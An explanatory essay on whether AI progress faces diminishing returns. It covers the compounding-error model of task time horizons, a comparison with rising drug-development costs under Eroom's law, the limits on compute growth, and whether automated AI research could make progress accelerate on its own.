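Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, offer a reason why shrinking gains in accuracy can produce large gains in time horizon. Suppose a task has *H* steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the errors are independent and any single error ruins the task, the model succeeds with probability p^H. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task it can complete half the time:

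H = ln 0.5 / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, the model can complete about 69 steps. Raising accuracy to 99.5% doubles that to 138. When errors are rare, *H* is approximately 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

| Accuracy per step | Gain in percentage points | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | – | 34 |
| 99% | 1 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 138 |
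| 99.75% | 0.25 | 277 |
| 99.875% | 0.125 | 554 |

A test of single steps would show progress almost stopping, even though the length of the tasks the model can complete keeps doubling. If the rows are seven months apart, that length doubles at the rate Kwa and colleagues originally found for time horizon.

The formula leaves out how much compute it takes to halve the error rate. If the error rate fell only as fast as removable loss, with an exponent of 0.093, each doubling of time horizon would take 1,700 times as much effective compute. Time horizon doubled about six and a half times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so effective compute would have had to grow by a factor of about 10^21, which is far more than it actually grew.

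Mistakes on real tasks must therefore have fallen much faster than loss. One likely reason is that loss counts every word in a text, including many that are unpredictable but irrelevant to doing a task well. Reinforcement learning can also reduce mistakes while barely changing the loss, as it did between GPT-4o and o3.

### Testing the idea

To test how well models carry out long tasks, Sinha and colleagues designed one that needs almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told the models to answer without reasoning first.

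All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but none stayed accurate for long. The best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models completed many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to diminish. Sinha and colleagues did not try to derive a scaling law, as they had at most four model sizes from each family.

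The models failed early because they became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with a perfect history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the problem. Their accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Using a larger model did not remove this effect.

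Reasoning did remove it, and also let models carry out far more steps in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

The experiments support the claim that reliability on simple steps can limit the length of tasks a model can complete. They are weaker evidence about METR's tasks, where a model may also fail because it chose a bad plan or lacks necessary knowledge. The formula describes a task that takes a person eight hours because it has hundreds of easy steps, but not one that takes eight hours because a single step is very hard.

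METR's data also fit the constant-error model poorly. Under that model, a system's 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 32%, of its 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was about a fifth. The model also implies that 30-minute tasks should be much harder than two-minute ones, but Nguyen and Fithian found them hardly any harder for AI systems. Tasks of the same length probably differ too much in difficulty for one error rate to describe them all.

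Real models can also notice and correct their mistakes, which the formula does not account for. A model that fixes half of its errors can complete tasks twice as long at the same accuracy per step, and one that fixes 90% can complete tasks ten times as long.

### The effect on doubling times

Diminishing returns in accuracy are compatible with a steady doubling time for time horizon. Suppose the error rate falls as effective compute raised to the power −*q*, and effective compute grows at a continuous rate *g*. The horizon then doubles every

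ln 2 / (q · g)

If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the doubling time is about three years with a *q* of 0.093, seven months with a *q* of 0.5 and three months with a *q* of 1. Each doubling time stays constant as long as effective compute keeps growing at that rate. Scaling laws are therefore not a reason to expect longer doubling times unless growth in effective compute slows.

Doubling times could shorten if developers found methods that reduced errors faster, or if models got better at correcting themselves. They could lengthen if the remaining errors were ones that extra compute does little to prevent, such as poor judgment about what to do next. In an extreme case, a model might always get at least 0.1% of steps wrong and be unable to correct them. It could not then complete tasks longer than about 693 steps even half the time, and its horizon would take longer and longer to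 double as it approached that limit. METR's horizons had shown no such flattening by May 2026, but its older tasks were too short to detect a limit much beyond 16 hours.

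## Is the rising cost of new drugs a precedent for AI?

Drug development is the best-known case of an industry that paid more and more for each advance even as its research tools got much better. AI developers' spending has grown far faster than drug companies' did, but AI capabilities have also grown very quickly. The cost of each doubling of time horizon is rising much faster than the cost of a new drug did, although the cost per hour of time horizon has probably been falling.

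### Eroom's law

In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards. At that rate, the cost of a new drug rises by about 8% a year. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, puts the total fall in drugs per billion dollars between 1950 and 2010 at roughly a hundredfold.

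Research tools improved greatly over the same period. Computer-aided drug design, X-ray crystallography and automated screening of large numbers of compounds all appeared or became far cheaper. DNA sequencing improved even faster than computer chips.

Drug research productivity fell because spending rose while the FDA kept approving 20 to 30 new drugs in a typical year until about 2010. Drugs are a clearer case of diminishing returns than corn, where steady research kept adding the same number of bushels each year. If *A* in Jones's equation is the number of drugs discovered so far, a hundredfold increase in research with no increase in yearly discoveries implies that φ is below 0, meaning that past discoveries make new ones harder to find.

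That conclusion assumes that nothing else changed, but a lot did. Approvals are also a crude measure of progress, because a COVID vaccine that protects billions of people counts the same as a drug that barely improves on an older one.

### Cheap old drugs

Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes of the rising cost of new drugs. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he told Lubroth that these causes still broadly explain the period up to 2010.

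One possible cause of the rising cost of new drugs is the "better than the Beatles" problem, in which a new drug has to compete with every older drug for the same illness. Many of those older drugs have lost their patents and sell for about a tenth of the price of a new branded drug. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. Companies therefore have little reason to develop another antidepressant, so they turn to illnesses such as advanced Alzheimer's disease, where research has mostly failed. The average cost of a new drug can then rise even if good antidepressants are as easy to find as ever.

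AI developers face similar competition from older models, which get cheaper every year. A customer who is happy with last year's capabilities won't pay much for better ones. A drug company that sees no market for a drug won't pay for the trials it needs for approval, so the drug is never counted among new approvals. But METR can measure a model's time horizon whether or not anyone buys the model, so cheap older models would lengthen AI's measured doubling times only if they reduced the revenue that pays for research.

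AI developers can also reuse more of their earlier work than drug companies can. A drug company that moves from developing drugs for depression to developing them for Alzheimer's disease has to start largely from scratch. An AI developer can train a new model using most of the methods behind the last one, and the new model is often better at many skills at once.

### Stricter rules and bigger budgets

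Regulation is another cause. Congress tightened the rules on drug approval in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, and later scandals led to more requirements, which regulators rarely relaxed. Scannell would no longer call this the "cautious regulator" problem, because regulators probably reflect what society expects of them. Few people would want to return to the 1950s, when doctors could treat patients as experimental material.

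Governments could slow AI in the same way, and a serious accident might start a similar ratchet. But a developer can usually train and test an AI model before seeking permission to release it. For example, METR's October assessment of Anthropic drew on scores for models that the public could not use. Rules on release would therefore delay public models without making research much less productive, while restricting training or experiments would slow the research itself.

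Scannell and colleagues also blamed companies' tendency to respond to problems by spending more. Drug research was so profitable until about 2000 that companies kept adding people and projects, and a big budget was a sign of status. Scannell thinks this tendency has probably changed since returns fell. BioSpace's *Pharma R&D Spend Drops 3.6% as Pipeline Prioritizations Take Shape* reports that the 16 largest drug companies spent $159 billion on research in 2025, down from $165 billion the year before.

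AI companies may be repeating the mistake. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to its securities filing (Forlini, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the company had total expenses of about $9.7 billion and revenue of $4.5 billion, so it depended on outside money. Drug companies in the early 1960s could pay for their own research because they earned about twice as much profit as they spent on it.

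Investors who expect huge returns can pay for a lot of duplicated work. Scannell describes a gold rush in cancer research, where high American prices have drawn many companies to a limited set of biological targets. Several AI developers training similar models at the same time could be wasting money in a similar way. This would raise the cost of progress even if ideas were no harder to find. It would also be hopeful, because developers could cut the waste without losing much progress.

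### More candidates, poor tests

The remaining cause is that drug companies put too much faith in brute force. They invested heavily in molecular biology and in screening huge collections of compounds, but success rates in clinical trials stayed flat for fifty years. About 90% of projects fail in these trials, although most of the drugs presumably worked well in cells and mice.

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley examine why the cost of new drugs has risen. They argue that the most important factor is how well a laboratory test predicts results in patients. Raising the correlation between test results and patient results by 0.1 can help as much as screening a hundred times as many compounds.

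Suppose, for illustration, that one compound in a hundred would work in patients, and that a laboratory test passes 80% of the good compounds and 20% of the bad ones. About one in 26 of the compounds that pass will work. A company that screens a hundred times as many compounds will find more good ones, but it will still have to run about 26 clinical trials for each useful drug. If the test passed only 2% of the bad compounds, the company would need between three and four trials per drug.

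Drug research became less productive partly because its best tests were less useful once they had led to effective drugs. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure predicted results in people well, so companies found effective drugs for both. Those drugs became cheap generics, and research moved on to illnesses for which the tests are poor.

Training ever-larger AI models is also a brute-force method, but it has worked much better than mass screening. One reason is that AI developers can test a finished model directly on many of the tasks they care about, whereas drug researchers use mice as stand-ins for patients.

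The comparison is more worrying for work that is hard to grade. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to mark answers, which developers have for much of mathematics and programming. As models master those tasks, more of the remaining work will be tasks, such as choosing a research question, that no quick test can reliably grade. This pattern fits both the unusable evaluations that models designed for METR and the gap Naam found between METR's horizons and OpenAI's. Of the four causes, poor tests seem the most likely to lengthen AI's doubling times.

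In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley also criticize the usual explanation for Eroom's law, that researchers picked the low-hanging fruit first. People who say this seldom define "low-hanging fruit", and they may underestimate how hard the old discoveries were. They also risk arguing in a circle if their only evidence that the remaining discoveries are harder is that research has become less productive.

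The difficulty parameter β has a similar problem, because it summarizes the decline without identifying the cause. A high β for drugs has little relevance to AI if it results from cheap generics and strict trials, but it could be very relevant if researchers ran out of problems with good tests.

### The improvement after 2010

The decline in new drugs per billion dollars stopped around 2010. In "Breaking Eroom's Law" (2020), Ringel and colleagues found a modest rise in that number, and yearly approvals have roughly doubled. In "The endless frontier" (2020), Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues used the histories of more than 50,000 projects between 1990 and 2017 and also found a recent increase in research productivity.

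Scannell attributes the improvement largely to better tests. When a disease has a simple genetic cause, researchers can identify the patients who share it and find laboratory tests that predict fairly well how they will respond to a drug. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases, which seldom come from a single faulty gene.

The number of approvals overstates the improvement, because many of the new drugs treat rare diseases and so have fewer eligible patients. Half of the 46 novel drugs in the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* for 2025 had orphan status, a designation for rare-disease treatments. Scannell said more recently, in the interview with Lubroth, that the number of drugs per billion dollars has been roughly flat since 2010.

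Other recent data also suggest the decline has paused rather than reversed. Endpoints News' *Pharma R&D spending in the US more than doubles in a decade* reports that members of PhRMA, the main lobby group for the American drug industry, doubled their worldwide research spending between 2013 and 2021 without a matching rise in new drugs. The health-data company IQVIA counted 79 new active substances launched worldwide in 2025 and expects an average of 70 to 80 a year over the next five years.

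Drug development costs are still rising. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* puts the average cost per drug at 20 large companies, including failures, at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $2.23 billion in 2024. The expected annual return on their late-stage drugs rose to 7.0%. Excluding GLP-1 drugs and related treatments for obesity and diabetes, it fell from 3.8% to 2.9%.

A decline that lasted sixty years can evidently stop when a new method makes some problems easier. But a single success can hide the trend elsewhere. Obesity drugs made up 1% of the projected value of these companies' late-stage drugs in 2022 and 25% in 2025. Reasoning models may similarly have hidden a slower underlying trend in AI.

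### A test with a ceiling

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that AI research already has sharply diminishing returns. Yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 percentage points to 3.6. These figures imply that points gained per dollar fell more than twentyfold. El Louadi concludes that AI progress is becoming more expensive and that AI is not speeding up its own development.

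The argument fails because MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so a model that already scores 90% cannot gain 16 points, however much it improves. The table uses the formula behind the ECI to show a hypothetical model whose capability rises by the same amount every year.

| Year | Score | Gain in points | Correct answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | 7.4 |
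| 3 | 95% | 7 | 20 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 55 |
| 5 | 99% | 1 | 148 |

The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to one even though the model improves at a steady pace. The gain would eventually shrink even if the model improved faster every year.

Measured by the share of mistakes removed, progress in El Louadi's figures would not have slowed. A gain of 16.1 points from a starting score of 44% removes 29% of a model's mistakes, and a gain of 3.6 points from 88% removes 30%.

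The spending figures are weak too. El Louadi combined estimates from several sources, including PitchBook and CB Insights, which mainly track investment in companies. Much of that money may not have gone to research on language models, and the figure for 2025 is a projection.

El Louadi is right that AI companies have had to spend much more to keep making progress. To find out whether each dollar now achieves less, we need a measure of progress that can keep rising.

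### Cost per doubling and cost per hour

Time horizon can rise without limit, so it allows a better comparison with drugs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. METR estimates that time horizon has doubled every 131 days for models since 2023, which is almost sevenfold growth a year. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical company that spends $1 billion on compute in its first year and starts with a time horizon of one hour.

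| Year | Spending | Horizon at end of year | Cost per doubling | Cost per hour added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | 6.9 hours | $0.36 billion | $170 million |
| 2 | $4 billion | 48 hours | $1.4 billion | $98 million |
| 3 | $16 billion | 328 hours | $5.7 billion | $57 million |

The cost of each doubling of AI's time horizon rises fourfold a year. Under Eroom's law, the cost of a new drug took 18 years to rise that much. But the cost of each extra hour of horizon falls by 42% a year, because the horizon grows faster than spending.

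That second result is sensitive to how fast the horizon doubles. Spending that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months, so the cost per hour falls only if the horizon doubles in less than six months. With METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the cost per hour would rise by about 10% a year, slightly faster than the cost of a new drug did.

Comparing a doubling of time horizon with a single new drug is also unfair to AI, because each doubling is a larger increase than the last, while a new drug always adds one to the total. For a fairer comparison, suppose drug companies have discovered 250 drugs and add 25 a year, while their research spending grows by 8% a year. They would take ten years to reach 500 drugs and another 20 to reach 1,000, and the second doubling would cost about seven times as much as the first. In the AI example, each doubling costs only 1.6 times as much as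 the one before. The cost rises so steeply each year because the time horizon doubles almost three times a year.

At the 131-day pace, AI therefore looks much better than drug development when both are measured in the same kind of unit. Each fixed gain in AI costs less than the one before, while in drug development it costs more. The cost of a doubling also rises less from one doubling to the next in AI.

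The cost per doubling is the more useful figure for forecasting doubling times, because it indicates how much more money developers would need to keep up the pace if past trends continued. But a rising cost per doubling does not prove that research is getting harder, because the cost is the rate of spending multiplied by the doubling time. If spending quadruples while the doubling time stays the same, the cost per doubling quadruples too, even if developers waste all the extra money.

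Compute spending also covers much more than research. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research, and about $2.7 billion on running its models to earn revenue. About 40% of its compute spending was therefore closer to a drug company's manufacturing costs than to its research budget.

If that share is growing, research compute is growing more slowly than total compute. For example, if running models for customers rises from 10% to 40% of compute spending in a year when total spending quadruples, research compute grows only 2.7-fold. With a 131-day doubling time, the research cost of each extra hour of horizon would then fall by about 61% a year instead of 42%.

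However, the compute spending figure leaves out researchers' salaries and covers only one company, whereas METR's trend is based on the best models from any developer and Eroom's law covers the whole drug industry. Including other AI developers would raise the cost of each doubling, but it would change how fast that cost rises only if their spending grew at a different rate. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, more slowly than Anthropic's, so the industry's cost per doubling has probably risen less than fourfold a year.

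### Repeating a capability and reaching the next one

The cost of repeating an advance can fall quickly while the cost of making the next one rises. Generic versions of an old drug often end up selling for about 10% of its original price, but that doesn't make a new drug cheaper to develop. In AI, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, much faster than the price of any generic drug.

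Training costs can diverge in the same way. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, a developer could reproduce a $1 billion model a year later for about $100 million. Meanwhile, a frontier company that quadruples its spending might pay $4 billion for its next model. AI progress would seem to get cheaper every year to someone who tracked only the copies, even as the cost of leading models rose in a pattern like Eroom's law, but many times faster.

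Cheap copies could make it harder to fund frontier AI models. A patent gives a drug company years to recover its costs before generics arrive, but AI developers get much less time before competitors catch up. If each model costs several times as much as the last and its developer has only months to earn the money back, investors may eventually refuse to fund the next one.

The drug industry's experience suggests that this could take a long time. Its financial returns on research began to fall around 2000, yet PhRMA's members still doubled their research spending in the eight years from 2013 to 2021. But Anthropic's compute spending has recently been doubling every six months, and at that pace investors would have to accept falling returns on much larger sums each year.

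## What happens if researchers and compute grow more slowly?

AI capability would probably take longer to double. Several forecasts place a slowdown in compute growth between about 2028 and 2031. The slowdown had not reached the leading companies by late 2026. Time horizon has recently grown faster than the most detailed published model of a compute slowdown can explain, so that model's dates deserve little confidence.

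### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues connect compute to time horizon in two ways. Training compute lengthens the horizon directly. Compute for experiments leads to better algorithms, which make each unit of training compute more effective. They describe algorithmic progress with Jones's equation, using experimental compute as the only research input. On the steady path,

growth in time horizon = m · (growth in training compute + r · growth in experimental compute)

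All the growth rates are continuous. *m* is the percentage by which time horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%, and *r* is the returns to research. If developers always split their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, this becomes

growth in time horizon = m(1 + r) · growth in compute

As long as *m* and *r* stay constant, the growth rate of time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *m* at 0.454, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. With an *r* of 0.95, close to Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, *m*(1 + *r*) is about 0.89. The table shows the resulting doubling times.

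| Yearly growth in compute | Example | Doubling time of time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | OpenAI, 2024 and 2025 | 7 months |
| 3-fold | The world's AI chips in 2025 | 9 months |
| 2-fold | – | 14 months |
| 1.55-fold | Analysts' spending forecast to 2030 | 21 months |
| 1.3-fold | No growth in spending | 36 months |

The first two examples come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which also reports that AI chips have delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year. Compute can therefore grow even if spending does not. The analysts' forecast comes from Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*, which reports a consensus that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will rise from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $2 trillion in 2030.

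Whitfill and colleagues also use their equation to estimate how fast algorithms must have improved to explain the growth in time horizon. They get about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 2-fold to 37-fold. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year over the same period, software accounted for about 46% of the growth, though given that interval the share could be anywhere from 31% to 71%.

### How good is the evidence?

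Between 2019 and 2025, time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, as they would if *m* and *r* never changed. To test whether *m* is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. If *m* is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should therefore give two straight lines with the same slope.

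A single slope relating time horizon to compute explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. The largest models fell a little below the line. Part of the reason may be that Meta trained every Llama model on the same text, so the larger ones had less data for their size. Adjusting for this raised the 91% to 95%. A curve that gradually flattens fit better still, at 97%. If that curve is right, each doubling of time horizon takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. The data are rough, because most horizons were estimated from benchmark scores and the direct measurements of Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones.

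This experiment tests only the direct effect of training compute, not whether algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments. That link accounts for almost half of the predicted slowdown. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate of 3.5-fold a year, halving the growth of training compute would slow the growth of time horizon by 27% instead of 50%. Some link is likely, because several of the biggest algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs, but nobody has measured how strong it is.

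Historical trends can't show whether compute, staff or spending on data drove algorithmic progress, because all three grew quickly in the same years. A period in which compute growth slowed while the other two kept growing quickly would be far more informative.

### Later dates for the same milestones

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then slows. They assumed compute per dollar would keep improving as before and compute growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate.

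If researchers and compute grow more slowly, AI would reach 50% reliability on month-long software tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as a straight extrapolation predicts. At 80% reliability, the delay for month-long tasks would be seven years. Week-long tasks at 50% reliability would be delayed by two years, or by seven if progress follows the flattening curve.

Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the doublings happen after the slowdown. Suppose the doubling time goes from seven months to 14 in 2028. A milestone two doublings away at that point arrives 14 months late, and one eight doublings away arrives almost five years late. The 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, so it is more than two doublings behind.

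For the same reason, these dates depend heavily on how far AI gets before compute growth slows. Time horizon had reached roughly 16 hours by May 2026, and if it keeps doubling every 131 days, it will reach 167 hours, about one working month, in summer 2027. The projected slowdown would then come too late to delay AI's reaching month-long tasks, though it could still delay year-long ones.

### Construction times

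Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued for Epoch AI in 2025 that compute growth would slow because larger projects take longer to build.

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
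| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

A long wait does not slow growth if investors are willing to order the next, larger project before the last one is finished. Edelman and Ho thought investors would be unwilling to do this because the returns are so uncertain. Investors would rather increase compute tenfold, see how much money the resulting models make, and then decide whether to do it again.

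One estimate is that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait, though a passage in the same article implies eight months. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. With longer waits it would take until about 2035, an average growth of 1.5-fold a year.

So far, spending on compute has sped up instead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

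One reason is that investors invested before they saw returns. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction program that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Investors committed much of the money before that revenue surged. They were willing to lend partly because Broadcom and Google, which profit from the project, agreed to cover some of the losses if the tenants stopped paying.

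AI companies have also avoided construction delays by taking over compute that others had already built. Anthropic, for example, now rents all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center. Companies can't keep doing this forever. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years. Epoch AI more recently estimated that the world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year, and at that rate the same rise would take just over three years. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, expects this even sooner.

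After that, the leading companies' compute can grow only about as fast as the world's, and the world's growth shows some signs of slowing. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in total capacity will fall towards 2.5-fold a year. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, that would lengthen the doubling time of time horizons only from about eight months to ten.

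Edelman and Ho were therefore wrong about how soon construction times would hold back individual companies, but they may still be right about the world as a whole.

### How far can each input grow?

OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow from the 8,000 employees it plans to have to about 84,000 five years later. Staff growth will probably have to slow, because hiring from competitors and universities mostly moves existing researchers between employers, and new researchers take years to train.

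Growth in research staff may matter less than it seems. When Whitfill and colleagues added staff to their model and left staff growth unchanged, halving compute growth slowed growth in time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The same equation implies that if compute keeps quadrupling, a hiring freeze would slow growth in time horizon by only about 6%. Their appendix seems to give people the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave to compute. With that weighting, a freeze would slow growth by 14%, still far less than halving compute growth would. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that a few exceptional researchers matter more than headcount.

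The capacity of OpenAI's data centers roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI plans slower growth from here. It expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and 12 gigawatts would mean growth of 2.5-fold a year. If capacity instead kept tripling every year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, close to the average electricity use of the United States.

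Large American power plants have usually taken two to six years to build. Compute Forecast's *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026) also lists local opposition to data centers as a growing political risk. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in years when its power use tripled, so more efficient chips help, but they would not come close to making up for a halt in new power supply.

**Capital.** Customers want more compute than the industry can provide. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a shortage despite record spending, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

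Even so, if Anthropic's compute spending, now about $40 billion a year, quadrupled every year until the end of 2030, the total would exceed $10 trillion. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that the company has committed to about $448 billion of spending over that period, which fits growth of roughly 1.5-fold a year. Anthropic can sign more contracts, so this is closer to a minimum than a forecast.

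The companies that build most of the data centers also have less spare cash than before. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending at five of the largest would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. From then on, they would have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or use up savings to keep increasing their spending. In *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum commenter expects funding for training systems to mostly level off around 2029–2031, unless AI can do almost any human job by then.

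**The size of the economy.** Epoch AI estimates that the world will spend close to $1 trillion on AI chips and data centers in 2026, almost 1% of its total output. Klein (2026) reports in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that US investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings has reached 2.5% of GDP, compared with an average of 1.3% between 2009 and 2024.

Once the leading companies use most of the world's AI compute, they can keep quadrupling their own only if total spending more than doubles every year. If spending doubled every year and world output grew by 5% a year, AI spending would equal world output in about seven years. Growth has to slow well before then, but the economy could probably support two or three more doublings. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whom Wachter quotes in an economics working paper, expects the industry to spend "multiple trillions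 a year by 2028 or 2029".

AI could raise this ceiling by making the economy grow faster, but Moll and Imas (2026) doubt that it will do so quickly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, they are very optimistic about AI's capabilities but consider 4–5% annual growth a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and more than 10% extremely unlikely. If they are right, AI spending can outgrow the economy for only a few more years, and compute growth will then depend mostly on better chips.

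### How have earlier predictions done?

People have repeatedly underestimated how much companies would spend on AI. Bruegel (2024), a European economics think tank, wrote that global AI hardware costs could exceed $1 trillion by the mid-2030s. Yearly spending on chips and data centers has come close to that about a decade early.

A prediction about training compute has been more accurate. In a 2025 podcast with Sevilla, Edelman expected growth in the compute used for the largest training runs to slow within about two years, from fivefold a year to perhaps between 2.5-fold and 3-fold. His reason was that companies had been making training runs longer and would not want them to last more than a few months. There is little public data, but training compute seems to have grown slowly at some leading companies since then.

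Capability growth did not slow down. If training compute stopped growing while experimental compute quadrupled every year, Whitfill and colleagues' equation would give a doubling time of 14 months. METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, or about four months, for models since 2023.

The simpler version of the model, in which training and experimental compute grow together, also predicts slower progress than METR has measured. To produce a 131-day doubling time, compute would have had to grow almost ninefold a year, more than twice as fast as it grew even at OpenAI. Some of the gap comes from METR's change of tasks, but probably not all of it.

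Reasoning models have plausibly increased the gain from each unit of compute, so *m* or *r* may now be higher. Time horizon could still be proportional to compute with the new values, in which case halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time from about four months to about nine. But if *m* and *r* can change this much within two years, the model is a poor basis for predicting dates in the 2030s.

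Compute growth could also slow only after AI has changed how research works. Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes there is no self-sustaining acceleration, and they say it applies only until such acceleration begins. In its original time-horizon paper, since retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected compute limits to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but it also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. The best models' horizons reached about that length in 2026, when compute growth at the leading companies had not yet slowed.

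## Can AI researchers make up for harder research?

AI systems that do research could make up for research getting harder if their numbers and skills grow fast enough. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster even if companies added no people or chips, which economists call self-sustaining acceleration. The available estimates put AI close to the threshold for this, with wide margins of error. In mid-2026, AI's contribution was probably still too small to cross it.

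### One number, two outcomes

Suppose AI systems can do everything that human researchers do, and a company runs them on a fixed number of chips. When its algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research input then rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, *A*, and Jones's equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of efficiency speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ because there are more researchers, and slows it by a factor of 2^β because the next discoveries are harder. If λ is larger than β, the returns to research, *r*, are above 1 and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down. The table compares AI researchers with a fixed human workforce when λ is 0.5.

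| *r* | β | Next doubling with a fixed human workforce | Next doubling with AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 times as long | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 times as long | The same |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.2 times as long | 0.84 times as long |

Doubling times lengthen in every row with a fixed human workforce. With AI researchers, they lengthen less or even shorten. If the first doubling in the bottom row takes 12 months, the fifth takes six.

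Automating research therefore does not guarantee that progress will accelerate. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that diminishing returns could prevent this. With an *r* of 0.5, a company that suddenly gained a million AI researchers would make faster progress at first, but each later doubling would take longer than the one before.

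### How much must AI help?

AI systems now do only part of the research, so efficiency gains increase research input less than they would under full automation. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by multiplying three quantities. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

*r* × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

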